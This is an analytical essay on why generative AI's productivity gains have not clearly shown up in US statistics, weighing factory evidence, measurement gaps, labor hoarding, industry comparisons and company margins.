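Estimates for computers are similar in size. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that counting the intangible investment tied to hardware and software would raise the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. For hardware alone, Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk on the same research, gives an error of 3.7% by 2016, built up over almost 50 years. If the 15.9% built up over a similar period, it averages about 0.3 percentage points a year.

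Chicago Booth reports an estimate that hidden AI investment came to 0.55% of output in 2017. AI spending has grown enormously since then, so the hidden part has probably grown too. But the method infers intangible investment from firms' stock market values, so if investors are too optimistic about AI, it will overestimate that investment.

### What happened in factories

The best evidence from individual workplaces comes from US manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2021 survey of plants and a second dataset that follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and then to 2021. The survey covered about 28,500 plants, of which 22.8% used any AI, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

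At first, AI use was associated with lower productivity. Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower total factor productivity (TFP) than otherwise similar plants. In the firm data, a comparison of each firm with its own earlier record shows a loss of about 2% between 2012 and 2017.

A third method gives a productivity loss of about 44%. It compares plants that named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants that didn't, so it measures the effect on marginal adopters, the roughly 3% of the sample that adopted AI only because expertise wasn't an obstacle. The method works only if AI expertise affects productivity solely through AI use. McElheran and colleagues do not treat 44% as typical, and it should not be applied to the whole economy.

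Results improved with time. Firms that used AI in 2017 had faster growth in sales, employment and output per worker over the next four years. Among younger businesses, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% higher growth in labor productivity. That is about as large as the early losses, although the figures cover different businesses and measures. The surveys don't record when each business adopted AI, so they can't show when the losses end. The comparison also leaves out firms that closed before 2021, which makes the recovery look better than it was for adopters as a whole.

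McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses to costly adjustment and not just to mismeasurement, and they have direct evidence. At plants that used more AI, half-finished goods piled up, the number of robots rose and the number of workers fell. Plants at least 25 years old lost the most, and about half of their loss came from dropping management routines that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with frontline employees. In an MIT Sloan article, McElheran says that AI requires "systemic change" and that the friction is worst for established firms. Counting the redesign as an asset would not make these losses disappear, so in factories the J-curve was more a lag than a measurement error.

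These systems did jobs such as checking quality, scheduling production and predicting when machines would break, and the data predate any effect from ChatGPT. An office can try a chatbot without stopping a production line, so the dip from generative AI may be shallower. It may also be shorter for new firms, which have no old routines to lose.

### What else the statistics miss

Statisticians can miss gains even when no one is reorganizing, partly because deflators may not capture better quality. Suppose a vendor adds an AI assistant to its office software without raising the price, and the software becomes 20% more useful. An ideal deflator would treat this as a fall in price, and the vendor's real output would rise by 20%. Brookings' *Counting AI*, a proposal for improving US statistics, says that software deflators are often too coarse or slow to do this.

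The error in measured growth is roughly the affected products' share of output multiplied by the yearly improvement that the deflators miss. If products that make up 5% of output improve 10% a year more than the deflators show, measured growth is 0.5 percentage points a year too low. That would be a large error, but neither Brookings nor Highfill and Samuels estimate its size for AI.

Some of this error would cancel out in GDP. If an insurer pays for the software as a running cost, statisticians understate both the vendor's output and the insurer's inputs. They credit the insurer with some of the vendor's productivity, but GDP comes out about right. The error remains when a household buys the software or a firm buys it as an investment.

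Poor deflators also understate the output of services that get cheaper, such as the accountant's tax returns. When a product isn't sold, statisticians often value it at what it cost to make. Brookings notes that they do this for AI systems that firms build for themselves. Valuing ordinary in-house software the same way would miss much of what AI does for programmers. If AI lets five programmers write what used to take ten, the software costs about half as much, so recorded investment may fall by half even though the firm has the same software. The missed gain could be substantial, because programming is one of the kinds of work that AI speeds up most.

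Statisticians value many government services at cost, so they can miss gains there too. If AI lets eight clerks issue as many permits as ten did, the office's recorded output may fall by a fifth along with its wage bill. But this can't explain weak growth in the main BLS productivity figure, which leaves out government.

Free services matter less here than they may seem to. If free chatbots were worth $50 a month to each of 200 million Americans, the total would be $120 billion a year, about 0.4% of a $30 trillion economy. This benefit is real, but GDP is not designed to include it. When employees use free chatbots at work, GDP includes any extra output their firm sells without counting the chatbot as an input, which makes measured productivity higher.

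The statistics also leave out some of AI's harms, including greater exposure to cyberattacks, loss of privacy and damage to the value of creative work. Brookings argues that a full account should subtract them.

Brookings gives a dollar figure for only one of these gaps, uncounted intangible investment. It cites research that put the total at about $800 billion a year in 2003, or roughly 7% of GDP at the time. So statisticians were missing a great deal long before generative AI. Measurement failure can explain AI's missing gains only if the gaps have grown since 2022 by several tenths of a percent of output each year.

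Highfill and Samuels looked for AI's effect in the existing accounts, which have no separate line for it. They compared industries in the top quarter for AI use with the rest and found that TFP growth in the top group was about 2 points a year higher after 2021. AI probably didn't cause this difference. In 2022, an industry could be in the top quarter with only 7.1% of its companies using AI. If AI users produced 7% of an industry's output, their TFP would have to grow about 30 points a year faster to raise the industry's growth by 2 points. Even if they were large firms with three times that share of output, their TFP would have to grow about 10 points a year faster. When Highfill and Samuels grouped industries by their AI use in 2018 instead, the difference fell to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. BEA's *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact* also stresses that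 the results are preliminary.

Brookings proposes that the national accounts track AI investment and AI services separately in the medium term. Sooner than that, AI companies would report how much text and other output their models produce for customers in each industry and region, converted to a common unit. The resulting index would measure how heavily firms use AI, whereas the Census survey mostly shows whether they use it at all. If recorded output stayed flat despite heavy use, slow adoption would be a less likely explanation. But the index could mislead, because a model that writes twice as many words for the same answer would appear twice as useful.

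### Saved time that never becomes output

Some of the missing gains won't appear with more time or better statistics. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the past week said it cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, which comes to 1.4% across all workers. About 70% of a typical user's saving came from a single task.

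If workers had spent all the saved time producing more, output per hour would have risen by about 1.4%. But the correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, practically zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly took the saved time as leisure on the job. A salaried employee who finishes a report an hour early may have no reason to start another one.

The survey is weaker evidence for this than the correlation suggests. Workers estimated both numbers themselves, and random errors in their estimates would push the correlation toward zero. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, which raises doubts about how they understood the question. Leisure's share of time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points, which accounts for less than half of the time saved.

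Suh and Oh say the missing productivity growth may be a "measurement artifact". That is fair if the aim is to measure how well off workers are, since an easier day is a real benefit. But if an employee is at work for the same hours and produces the same amount, labor productivity has not changed, and the statistics are right. Productivity won't rise later either unless someone has a reason to use the spare hours. Managers could use them by setting higher targets or hiring fewer people. Comparing salaried staff with people who are paid by the job is one way to check whether workers are keeping the time AI saves them. Freelancers who save time with AI can take on more work, so their output should rise even if salaried workers' output doesn't.

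Bottlenecks can also keep the saving from increasing output. Suppose a software team can write 10 changes a week and its senior engineers can review 10. If AI lets the team write 20, it still releases only 10 a week because the engineers can't review more, and the number waiting for review grows by 10 each week.

Training more reviewers would fix this, but reorganizing can't remove every bottleneck. A drug company that finds promising molecules faster still has to wait to see whether patients improve. Cho and colleagues argue that fixed goals and layers of management can also cancel AI's gains, but their case is theoretical and they don't measure how often this happens. Bottlenecks could also end suddenly. If an AI became good enough to review code, the software team's output could jump to 20 changes a week without any gradual learning first.

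### What would count against a lag

Economists who expect a lag can explain away almost any disappointing result by saying it is still too early. They can point to steam power, which took nearly 50 years to measurably raise productivity growth. But such historical comparisons are biased because they leave out technologies that never raised productivity.

The slow-adoption explanation is testable only if it predicts something about firms today. The most useful figure is a count of finished work per paid hour, such as insurance claims settled or permits issued, with a check that quality has not changed. Such counts don't depend on deflators, the price indexes used to adjust output for inflation, so they help to distinguish slow adoption from gains the statistics miss.

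| What is happening | Finished work per paid hour | What would release or reveal the gain |
|---|---|---|
| The firm has barely adopted AI | Flat | Wider and deeper use |
| Staff are redesigning the work | Flat or lower | Finishing the redesign |
| The statistics miss the gain | Higher | Better deflators or direct counts |
| Workers take the gain as leisure | Flat | Higher targets or fewer paid hours |
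| Another stage limits output | Flat, with a growing queue | Speeding up that stage |

If direct counts of work done rise across many firms while official output stays flat, it becomes much more likely that the statistics are missing gains. Actual prices can provide similar evidence. If the counts are also flat, better deflators won't reveal a gain in the amount of work done.

New firms are a good test of whether a lag explains flat counts. A company that started in 2025 and built its work around AI has no old process to replace. If the need to reorganize is holding back older firms, the new company should be ahead of its competitors within a few years. In the factory data, younger businesses did better with AI, which fits this explanation. Suppose such companies are no more productive by the end of 2028 than similar new firms that use little AI. If we give that result a 20% chance if a lag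 is the cause and a 60% chance if AI's capability is overstated, it favors overstated capability by a factor of 3.

Among established firms, those that finished reorganizing around AI several years ago should be doing better than those that have just begun. In the factory data, faster growth was visible within about four years, so firms that rebuilt their work around generative AI in 2024 should show some advantage by 2028. A comparison has to include the adopters that failed, or it will show a gain even if AI did nothing for the average firm.

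The J-curve also predicts that firms are spending more and more time on training and redesign. If surveys showed that this effort was small, or that it had leveled off while measured productivity growth stayed weak, the J-curve could not be causing the statistics to miss large gains.

None of this gives a date by which gains must appear in the national figures. AI is spreading faster than the electric motor did. About a quarter of US firms were using it within four years of ChatGPT's release, though many use it only lightly. A long lag is plausible while use stays light, but it would be much harder to defend if most large firms had used AI in their main work for five years, had finished reorganizing around it, and still got no more done per hour.

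## Reading the productivity statistics

The four explanations predict different productivity statistics for 2027 and after, but the headline figure, output per hour, does little to distinguish them. It could grow quickly under any of them while companies are still building data centers. Total factor productivity (TFP) is more useful, as is the gap in productivity growth between industries with high AI exposure, where AI could do or assist much of the work, and those with low exposure.

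| Explanation | Output per hour | TFP | Gap between high- and low-exposure industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated capability | Falls back toward 1.5% a year once building slows | Keeps growing by 1% a year or less | No wider than before 2020 |
| Insufficient reliability | Little effect from AI, then a jump | Little effect, then a jump | Widens suddenly, first where errors are cheap or easy to catch |
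| Slow adoption | Speeds up gradually | Weak while firms reorganize, then faster | Widens gradually, starting with early adopters |
| Gains the statistics miss | Grows more slowly than counts of finished work | Too low | Stays narrow until price indexes improve |

In the last row, the gap could even shrink, because price indexes that miss AI's price cuts understate output most in the industries where AI helps most. The official figures would then look much the same as if AI's capability were overstated.

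### Which parts of growth can come from using AI

Adding labor quality and utilization to the earlier formula divides growth in output per hour into four parts:

growth in output per hour = contribution of capital per hour + contribution of labor quality + growth in utilization + growth in utilization-adjusted TFP

Labor quality rises when hours shift toward groups of workers who earn more, such as older and better-educated ones. Utilization is how hard firms work the staff and equipment they already have. Utilization-adjusted TFP is whatever growth remains. BLS does not estimate utilization separately, so its TFP figures include it.

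Output per hour rose 2.2% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Capital per hour contributed 0.9 points, labor quality 0.4 and total factor productivity (TFP) 0.8 (the parts don't add up to 2.2 because of rounding). In 2024, output per hour rose 3.0%, and TFP contributed 1.5 points. So TFP growth fell by almost half in a year when more firms were taking up AI.

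The contribution of capital is weak evidence of whether AI is useful. An idle data center raises capital per hour but lowers TFP, because it adds to inputs without adding to output. Capital per hour also grows faster when hours grow more slowly. It grew by 2.3% in 2025, compared with 1.8% a year from 2007 to 2019. About 0.3 percentage points of that difference came from faster growth in capital and 0.2 from slower growth in hours.

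Labor quality can mislead too. It usually rises in recessions, because younger and less-educated workers are more likely to lose their jobs. If firms used AI in place of junior staff, average labor quality and output per hour would both rise, even if none of the remaining staff got more done. Higher utilization is also poor evidence, because it means people are working harder or machines are running longer, and it tends to reverse.

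That leaves TFP, but TFP also includes economies of scale, better management, and the movement of workers and capital to more productive firms. It can also leave out some of AI's benefit. Suppose an insurer pays $1 million a year for AI servers and software, which let the same staff handle $1.5 million more business. Growth accounting assumes that capital earns what it costs, so it credits $1 million to capital and only $500,000 to TFP. If AI companies charged close to what their products are worth, TFP would barely move even if the products were very useful. Soto and colleagues warn that statisticians may misattribute AI's gains between capital and TFP.

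### Where the faster growth came from

*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026, San Francisco Fed) reports that output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022. Capital and utilization together contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), adjusted for utilization, rose only from 0.5% to 0.7% a year. It was about 2% between 1996 and 2004, when computers and the internet spread.

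TFP therefore accounts for about 0.2 points of a one-point acceleration. If AI caused all 0.2 points, it would have added about 0.65% to output per hour over three and a quarter years (0.2 × 3.25), which is close to Furman's estimate of 0.5%. Both TFP figures are rounded, so the true difference could be from 0.1 to 0.3 points.

Total factor productivity (TFP) plays a larger role in the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. TFP growth rose from 0.6% a year in 2007–19 to 1.0% a year in 2019–25, which accounts for more than half of the rise in labor productivity growth. But the later period includes three years before ChatGPT had any effect, and the figures aren't adjusted for changes in how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

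The timing also makes it unlikely that AI started the recent pickup in productivity growth. In a brief for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson finds that output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and, after a large swing during the pandemic, by about 2.2% a year from mid-2022. AI investment was still small compared with the economy in 2022. Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates, which could have raised productivity by moving people into better-run firms. Syverson adds that AI could be contributing now even if something else started the pickup, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the fast growth lasts.

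The most recent figures for utilization-adjusted TFP are weak. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that adjusted TFP grew by only 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. The August update of the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* shows that adjusted TFP fell by 0.42% over the year to the second quarter, while unadjusted TFP rose by 1.1%.

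The adjustment relies mainly on hours per worker. When people work longer weeks, they usually also work harder and run their equipment for longer, so a longer week suggests higher utilization. On this measure, utilization rose at annual rates of 2.3% and 1.9% in the first two quarters of 2026, and adjusted TFP fell at a rate of more than 2% in both. Firms' technology probably didn't get that much worse in six months. Any error in estimated utilization causes an equal and opposite error in adjusted TFP, so these figures are good evidence against a large surge but are too imprecise to distinguish zero growth from growth of half a percent.

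### Comparing industries

If AI use is raising productivity, productivity should be growing faster in the industries that use AI most. To test this, Syverson calculates each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying the sector's own productivity growth by its share of all hours worked. He then compares the change in this contribution between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the share of the sector's firms that used AI in the 2025 Census survey, counting large firms more heavily.

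Sectors that used more AI tended to have larger increases in productivity growth, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, with little AI use and a large acceleration in productivity. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles. Syverson acknowledges the danger of dropping an inconvenient observation, and there is good reason to keep retail in the sample. It shows that productivity in a large sector can speed up a lot for reasons that have little to do with AI, which could also be true of sectors that use AI heavily.

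Economists at the Kansas City Fed found, using quarterly data, that industries with more AI users had faster productivity growth between late 2023 and mid-2025. AI use accounts for 19% of the differences in growth between industries (an R² of 0.19). But it accounts for only 3% of the differences in how much industries' contributions to national productivity growth have changed since 2010–19. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, even though manufacturers use less AI.

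The two results differ partly because some industries that use a lot of AI were already growing fast. The first comparison includes that earlier growth in AI's apparent effect, while the second subtracts it. The second also depends on industry size, so a small industry could improve a lot without adding much to the national total.

The first relationship is also too steep for AI to be the main cause, as in the industry comparison by Highfill and Samuels. If firms using AI were of average size, their productivity would have had to grow about 20 percentage points a year faster than other firms' to produce that relationship. More likely, fast-growing, technically skilled industries were quicker to try AI.

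A few industries account for nearly all of the recent growth. When the Kansas City Fed's economists rank industries from the lowest contribution to the highest and add up the contributions, industries producing about 64% of the economy's output contribute nothing on balance, and the rest supply the whole 2.5% a year. Much of the growth within professional services came from computer systems design, which could reflect either gains from using AI or strong demand for building it.

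Other comparisons show little sign of an effect from AI. Li looks at the four sectors with the highest AI use (professional services, information, finance and education) and finds that only professional services contributed noticeably more to growth in 2024–25 than before the pandemic. Soto and colleagues sort industries into high, medium and low exposure to AI. They find faster growth in the high group, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. They suggest watching for a wider gap between the high and low groups.

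### A surge in the information sector

The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers, may be an early example of that wider gap. Its output per worker rose 13.70% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.17% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). Average growth since 2010 was 7.68% for the sector and 1.22% for the economy, so the gap widened from about 6.5 percentage points to 11.5.

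This is large enough to matter nationally. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but its inflation-adjusted output per worker is about four times the national average, so it produces around 7% of national output on that measure. If it grew six percentage points faster than usual, it would add about 0.4 points to national growth (0.07 × 6).

However, these figures measure output per worker and don't account for capital. A company that rents out computing power can open a building full of new servers and hire very few people to run it. The sector's output per worker then rises sharply, even if customers do nothing useful with the servers. The gains also aren't general. Productivity in wired telecommunications fell by 10.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026).

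Comparing software publishers with data centers would help. If programmers are producing much more with AI, productivity should rise at software publishers too, even after subtracting the contribution of new equipment. If nearly all of the surge is at data centers, it reflects the building and selling of AI.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published total factor productivity (TFP) figures by industry on November 20, 2026. Targeted News Service reported that TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade. For 2024, the BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) counted increases in 13 of 21, led by retail and farming. The comparison is rough because the number of industries changed, and the BLS's *Revised Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2026) later updated the 2024 figures.

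Industry TFP is a stricter test than output per hour because it accounts for capital and purchased energy, materials and services as well as labor. A wholesaler's AI subscription counts as a purchased service, so it raises the industry's TFP only if it is worth more than it costs.

Fewer industries showed productivity gains as AI use spread, and the largest gain was in wholesale trade, which Soto and colleagues put in their medium-exposure group. If AI use were already a major source of growth, we would expect more industries to gain, with the heaviest users near the top. Output per hour in wholesale trade rose 4.4%, with output up 3.1% and hours down 1.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). Wholesalers may well use AI to forecast demand or process orders, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from AI rather than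 from warehouse robots or ordinary cost cutting.

A simple count of industries also gives small and large ones the same weight, which is how TFP could fall in most industries in a year when it rose 0.8% for private nonfarm business. The November figures are therefore evidence against large, widespread gains by 2025, but they help much less in explaining why such gains are missing, because all four explanations allow for a weak year.

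### Released workers or better technology

The main alternative to the AI explanation is the release of hoarded labor. Firms hoard labor when they keep more workers than they currently need, usually because they expect demand to return and don't want to hire and train people again. If they later let the extra workers go, or don't replace those who leave, output stays the same while hours fall, so output per hour rises without any new technology.

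CSIS argues that productivity growth rose after the pandemic because labor input grew more slowly. Output per hour grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and by 2.4% a year after 2022. Output itself grew no faster than before, while annual growth in labor input fell by about 1.3 percentage points.

AI could also slow growth in hours by letting firms produce the same output with fewer people, so CSIS compares industries to separate the two explanations. None of its six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, predicts which industries cut back on hours after 2022 or which had faster productivity growth through 2024. The amount of labor an industry had hoarded through 2021 does predict the slowdown in hours, and it still does in regressions that hold each AI measure fixed.

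This is the best evidence for the cyclical reading, but it has two weaknesses. An industry whose hours were unusually high in 2021, for any reason, would tend to have slower hours growth afterwards, so part of the relationship may be a return to normal. The data also end in 2024, when AI agents could complete very little work on their own. CSIS can rule out effects that were large enough to move whole industries by 2024, but not effects that began in 2025 or 2026.

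Hoarding also becomes a less plausible explanation with each further year of fast growth, because firms can release each surplus worker only once. For hoarding to explain an extra 1.1 points of growth a year for three years, firms would have had to start with about 3.3% more hours than they needed, which is possible after a pandemic. But output per hour rose another 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which would bring the required surplus to about 4%.

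CSIS also contrasts the current pickup with the late 1990s, when output growth rose from about 3% a year to 5%. It thinks recent years look more like the recoveries after the 2001 and 2009 recessions, when productivity rose because hours fell faster than output. But a shortage of new workers may explain part of the gap in output growth between the late 1990s and now. Hours grew by 1.7% a year in the 1990s but only 0.5% a year from 2019 to 2025. If hours had grown at the slower rate, the late-1990s boom would have produced output growth of about 3.8%. Output grew by 2.6% in 2025, so the comparison still supports CSIS's view, but less strongly than the 5% figure suggests.

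CSIS describes hours as falling today, which is also a little too strong. Hours fell by 0.1% in 2024 but rose by 0.4% in 2025. Unemployment has stayed close to 4.1% since late 2024 despite weak job growth, and Li interprets this as a sign that the supply of workers and the demand for them slowed together. If firms had mainly been cutting workers they didn't need, unemployment would probably have risen.

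Some of the missing hours may have been worked but not counted. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* explains that employers often include unauthorized immigrants when they report headcounts to BLS, but leave them out of the unemployment insurance records that BLS later uses to correct its job totals. If uncounted hours grow by 0.2% of the total each year, measured productivity growth is 0.2 points too high. This undercount has the opposite effect from the measurement failures that hide AI's gains.

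The optimistic reading relies more on history. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that assumes the economy switches between long periods of fast and slow productivity growth. Using output per hour, the model gave a 57% chance at the end of 2025 that a fast period had begun. With TFP, it gave only 21%. The model's answer was similarly unclear when it was run on data ending in 1997, several years into what turned out to be a boom, and output per hour again gave the higher probability.

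So a boom can look like this in its early years. To know whether the pattern is good evidence of one, we also need to know how often the model gave similar readings before growth faded. If it gave them as often then as before booms, the resemblance to the 1990s is not evidence for either outcome.

For 2022 to 2024, industry patterns and timing both favor the cyclical reading over AI. The last two years are harder to judge because the information sector's surge and the persistence of fast growth support the optimistic reading, but weak TFP and the narrow spread of gains in 2025 count against it. An AI contribution of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year would fit all of this evidence.

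### How long it takes to confirm an acceleration

Quarterly productivity growth is so erratic that economists need many quarters to confirm a change in the trend. Suppose the quarterly figures, at annual rates, have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, meaning that they typically miss the underlying trend by about that much. The average of n quarters then has a standard error of 2.5 ÷ √n. If we count an acceleration as confirmed when the average is two standard errors above the old trend, the number of quarters needed is:

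n = (2 × standard deviation ÷ acceleration)²

For the acceleration Syverson finds, from 1.5% to 2.2%, this gives (2 × 2.5 ÷ 0.7)², or about 51 quarters. The figures would confirm it in early 2035, counting from the third quarter of 2022. The 1.5-point acceleration Goldman Sachs projects would take about 11 quarters to confirm. If it began in January 2027, the figures for the third quarter of 2029 would confirm it.

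A standard deviation of 2.5 points seems slightly high but reasonable given recent data. BLS figures reported by The Productivity Institute and Newsroom America show quarterly growth ranging from -1.8% to 4.9% between the first quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The San Francisco Fed's series gives about 1.9 for the four quarters of 2023 and the four ending in mid-2026. Both samples are small and mix early and revised figures, so neither rules out 2.5.

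| Standard deviation | Quarters to confirm 0.7 points | Quarters to confirm 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 33 | 7 |
| 2.3 | 43 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 51 | 11 |

Utilization-adjusted TFP is closer to what we want to measure, but using it doesn't shorten the wait because it is no less erratic. Its standard deviation was about 2.5 in the same eight quarters of San Francisco Fed data.

The calculation assumes that the new growth rate is constant and that each quarter's error is independent of the last. If BLS overestimates output in one quarter and corrects it in the next, the errors partly cancel and the average settles sooner. The average takes longer to settle if firms shed surplus workers for several years, because the errors then all go in the same direction.

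It also assumes that we know the old trend exactly. An estimate of that trend from the 40 quarters of the 2010s has a standard error of about 0.4 points (2.5 ÷ √40). Two standard errors are then about 0.8 points even with unlimited new data, so this test would probably never confirm an acceleration of 0.7 points. Confirming an acceleration of 1.5 points would take about 16 quarters instead of 11.

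Even when the acceleration is real, the test has only a 50% chance of confirming it by the stated date, because the measured average will be below its true value half the time. For an 80% chance, the waits roughly double, to 103 and 22 quarters.

Governments can't wait that long. The Congressional Budget Office added an assumption about AI's effect on productivity to its main forecast in February 2026. CSIS estimates that federal borrowing over ten years will be about $2.2 trillion higher than projected if the part of the productivity pickup due to slower growth in hours worked reverses completely.

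Comparing industries is faster, mainly because AI's effect should be larger in some of them. If industries producing 30% of output account for all of the 0.7-point acceleration, their growth must rise by about 2.3 points (0.7 ÷ 0.3). Growth is more erratic in groups of industries than in the whole economy, so suppose the gap in growth between high- and low-exposure groups has a standard deviation of 4 points. Confirming that this gap has widened by 2.3 points would then take about 12 quarters instead of 51.

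The comparison also removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession or a general undercount of hours, but not differences unrelated to using AI. The information sector was pulling ahead of the rest of the economy long before ChatGPT, so the test is whether the gap is now wider than the old one. The comparison should also leave out data centers and other businesses that mainly build or sell AI. Insurers, law firms and accountants are better subjects because they mostly use AI rather than sell it, although their output is among the hardest to measure.

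## Reading company earnings and prices together

Profits and revenue are in current dollars, so a faulty price index can't distort them as it distorts productivity figures. But company accounts show only the savings that a company keeps. If AI makes insurance claims cheaper to handle, the insurer may keep the money as profit, charge customers less, pay its staff more, or pay it to the firm that supplies the AI:

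saving per job = rise in profit + cut in price + rise in pay + payment to AI suppliers

Competition tends to turn higher profits into lower prices, so AI may have saved companies money even if their profits are flat. We need to look at both profits and prices to tell.

### What happens to a 10% saving

Suppose every firm in an industry charges $100 for a job that costs it $90. Each firm's profit margin, the share of revenue left after costs, is 10%. One firm then uses AI to cut its costs by 10%, to $81. Its rivals still charge $100, so it can too, and its margin rises to 19%.

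Rivals copy the method and undercut each other. Suppose this continues until the firms that use AI are back to making $10 a job, at a price of $91. A firm with the old costs now makes only $1 a job.

| Stage | Price | Margin with AI | Margin without AI | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No firm uses AI | $100 | – | 10% | 10% |
| One firm uses it | $100 | 19% | 10% | About 10% |
| Half the firms use it | $91 | 11% | 1% | 6% |
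| All firms use it | $91 | 11% | – | 11% |

Halfway through, the average margin is lower than before anyone used AI. At the end, the industry does the same work at 10% lower cost, but its margin is only one point higher than at the start.

Revenue per worker can also fail to show the saving. Suppose wages are the only cost and each worker costs $90,000 a year. A worker who used to finish 1,000 jobs a year now finishes 1,111. If the price per job falls from $100 to $91, the revenue from that worker's jobs rises from $100,000 to about $101,100 a year. Output per worker has risen 11%, but revenue per worker has risen only about 1%.

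The share of a cost saving that reaches customers depends on the market. BEA's *AI’s Relationship With Costs and Prices* notes that competitive firms would probably pass lower costs on to buyers. A textbook monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve passes on only half. Long contracts also delay price cuts, since a client who signed for three years can't demand a lower price until renewal.

### What each explanation predicts

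| Explanation | Margins outside technology | Gap between leading and lagging firms in one industry | Prices of exposed services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated capability | Flat, or lower by the cost of the AI | No wider than before | Keep rising with wages |
| Insufficient reliability | Flat, then higher for a while | Widens suddenly where errors are cheap or easy to catch | Fall first for low-stakes work |
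| Slow adoption | Flat or lower during reorganization, then higher for a while | Widens, then narrows as rivals catch up | Fall after several rivals have adopted AI |
| Gains the statistics miss | Flat where competition is strong | Narrow if most firms already use AI | Fall, but official indexes don't show it |

The services exposed to AI include translation, software, legal work and customer support. If reliability is the obstacle, the price of translating product reviews should fall well before the price of translating drug leaflets. Similarly, the price of answering questions about lost passwords should fall before the price of drafting court filings. If capability is overstated, none of these prices should fall much relative to wages.

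If slow adoption is the reason, new companies with low costs should cut prices first. Established firms may report lower profits for a while, because they count most retraining and redesign as an expense. The J-curve therefore appears in company accounts as well as productivity figures.

If margins are flat and the statistics are missing large gains, most of those gains must be reaching customers through lower prices or better service. Large gains in profits, pay or AI suppliers' revenue would be visible without a deflator, because all three are measured in dollars.

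The gap in profit margins between firms in the same industry is more useful than the average margin because tariffs, interest rates and weak demand affect all of them. But a gap alone is weak evidence that AI raised margins. Yotzov and colleagues find that larger and more productive firms are more likely to use AI, so the leaders were probably ahead before they adopted it. A gap that widens after adoption is better evidence.

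Comparing big technology companies with small firms doesn't provide that test. The investment firm Apollo (2026) shows revenue per employee rising at the largest technology companies and falling at small listed companies, but the two groups are in different businesses, and Apollo attributes part of the difference to higher interest rates.

### Profits outside technology

Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, has argued repeatedly that AI is not paying off for the companies that buy it. In October 2026, he wrote in Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to US companies outside technology.

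Slok splits the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, into the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) and the other 493. Margins at the seven rose from around 15% in the first quarter of 2023 to 25% in the first quarter of 2026, while margins at the rest stayed near 10%, according to Fortune (2026). Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports that revenue per worker at the 493 also looks flat.

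This split only roughly separates technology companies from the rest, since Tesla mainly sells cars and the 493 include software companies and chipmakers. But *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026), an August note, sorts companies by sector and reaches the same result. Margins are stuck near 6% for makers of consumer staples and near 8% for sellers of less essential consumer goods. Energy and materials companies have lost most of their gains from 2022 and 2023. Health care margins have halved since 2015, which shows that other forces can move margins far more than AI has so far.

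These figures are good evidence that companies did not make large savings and keep them. If a typical company had cut its costs by 10% and held its prices, its margin would have risen from 10% to 19%, which would be obvious in the data. The figures are much weaker evidence against small savings. If payroll is 30% of a company's revenue and AI saves 0.3% of payroll, the margin rises by only 0.09 percentage points even if the company keeps all the savings, which is too little to see on a chart.

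Flat margins also can't rule out large savings that companies passed on to customers. Suppose the chance of seeing flat margins is 80% if AI has saved little and 50% if it has saved a lot. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6 in favor of small savings. "Zero financial payoff" may be a fair description for shareholders, but AI could still have raised productivity.

Flat margins tell us little about their cause, as Slok's own explanations show. In July, Slok blamed regulation, data protection and the effort of fitting AI into existing work, and thought the gains might come eventually. The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains outside tech could take "well beyond …"* reports a similar argument about banks, hospitals and drug companies, where the gains might take five years instead of five months. Both accounts describe slow adoption. By October, Slok was also arguing that business intelligence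 is mostly judgment, and that AI doesn't understand accountability, trust or unwritten rules. This explanation is closer to overstated capability, though the margin figures were much the same as in July.

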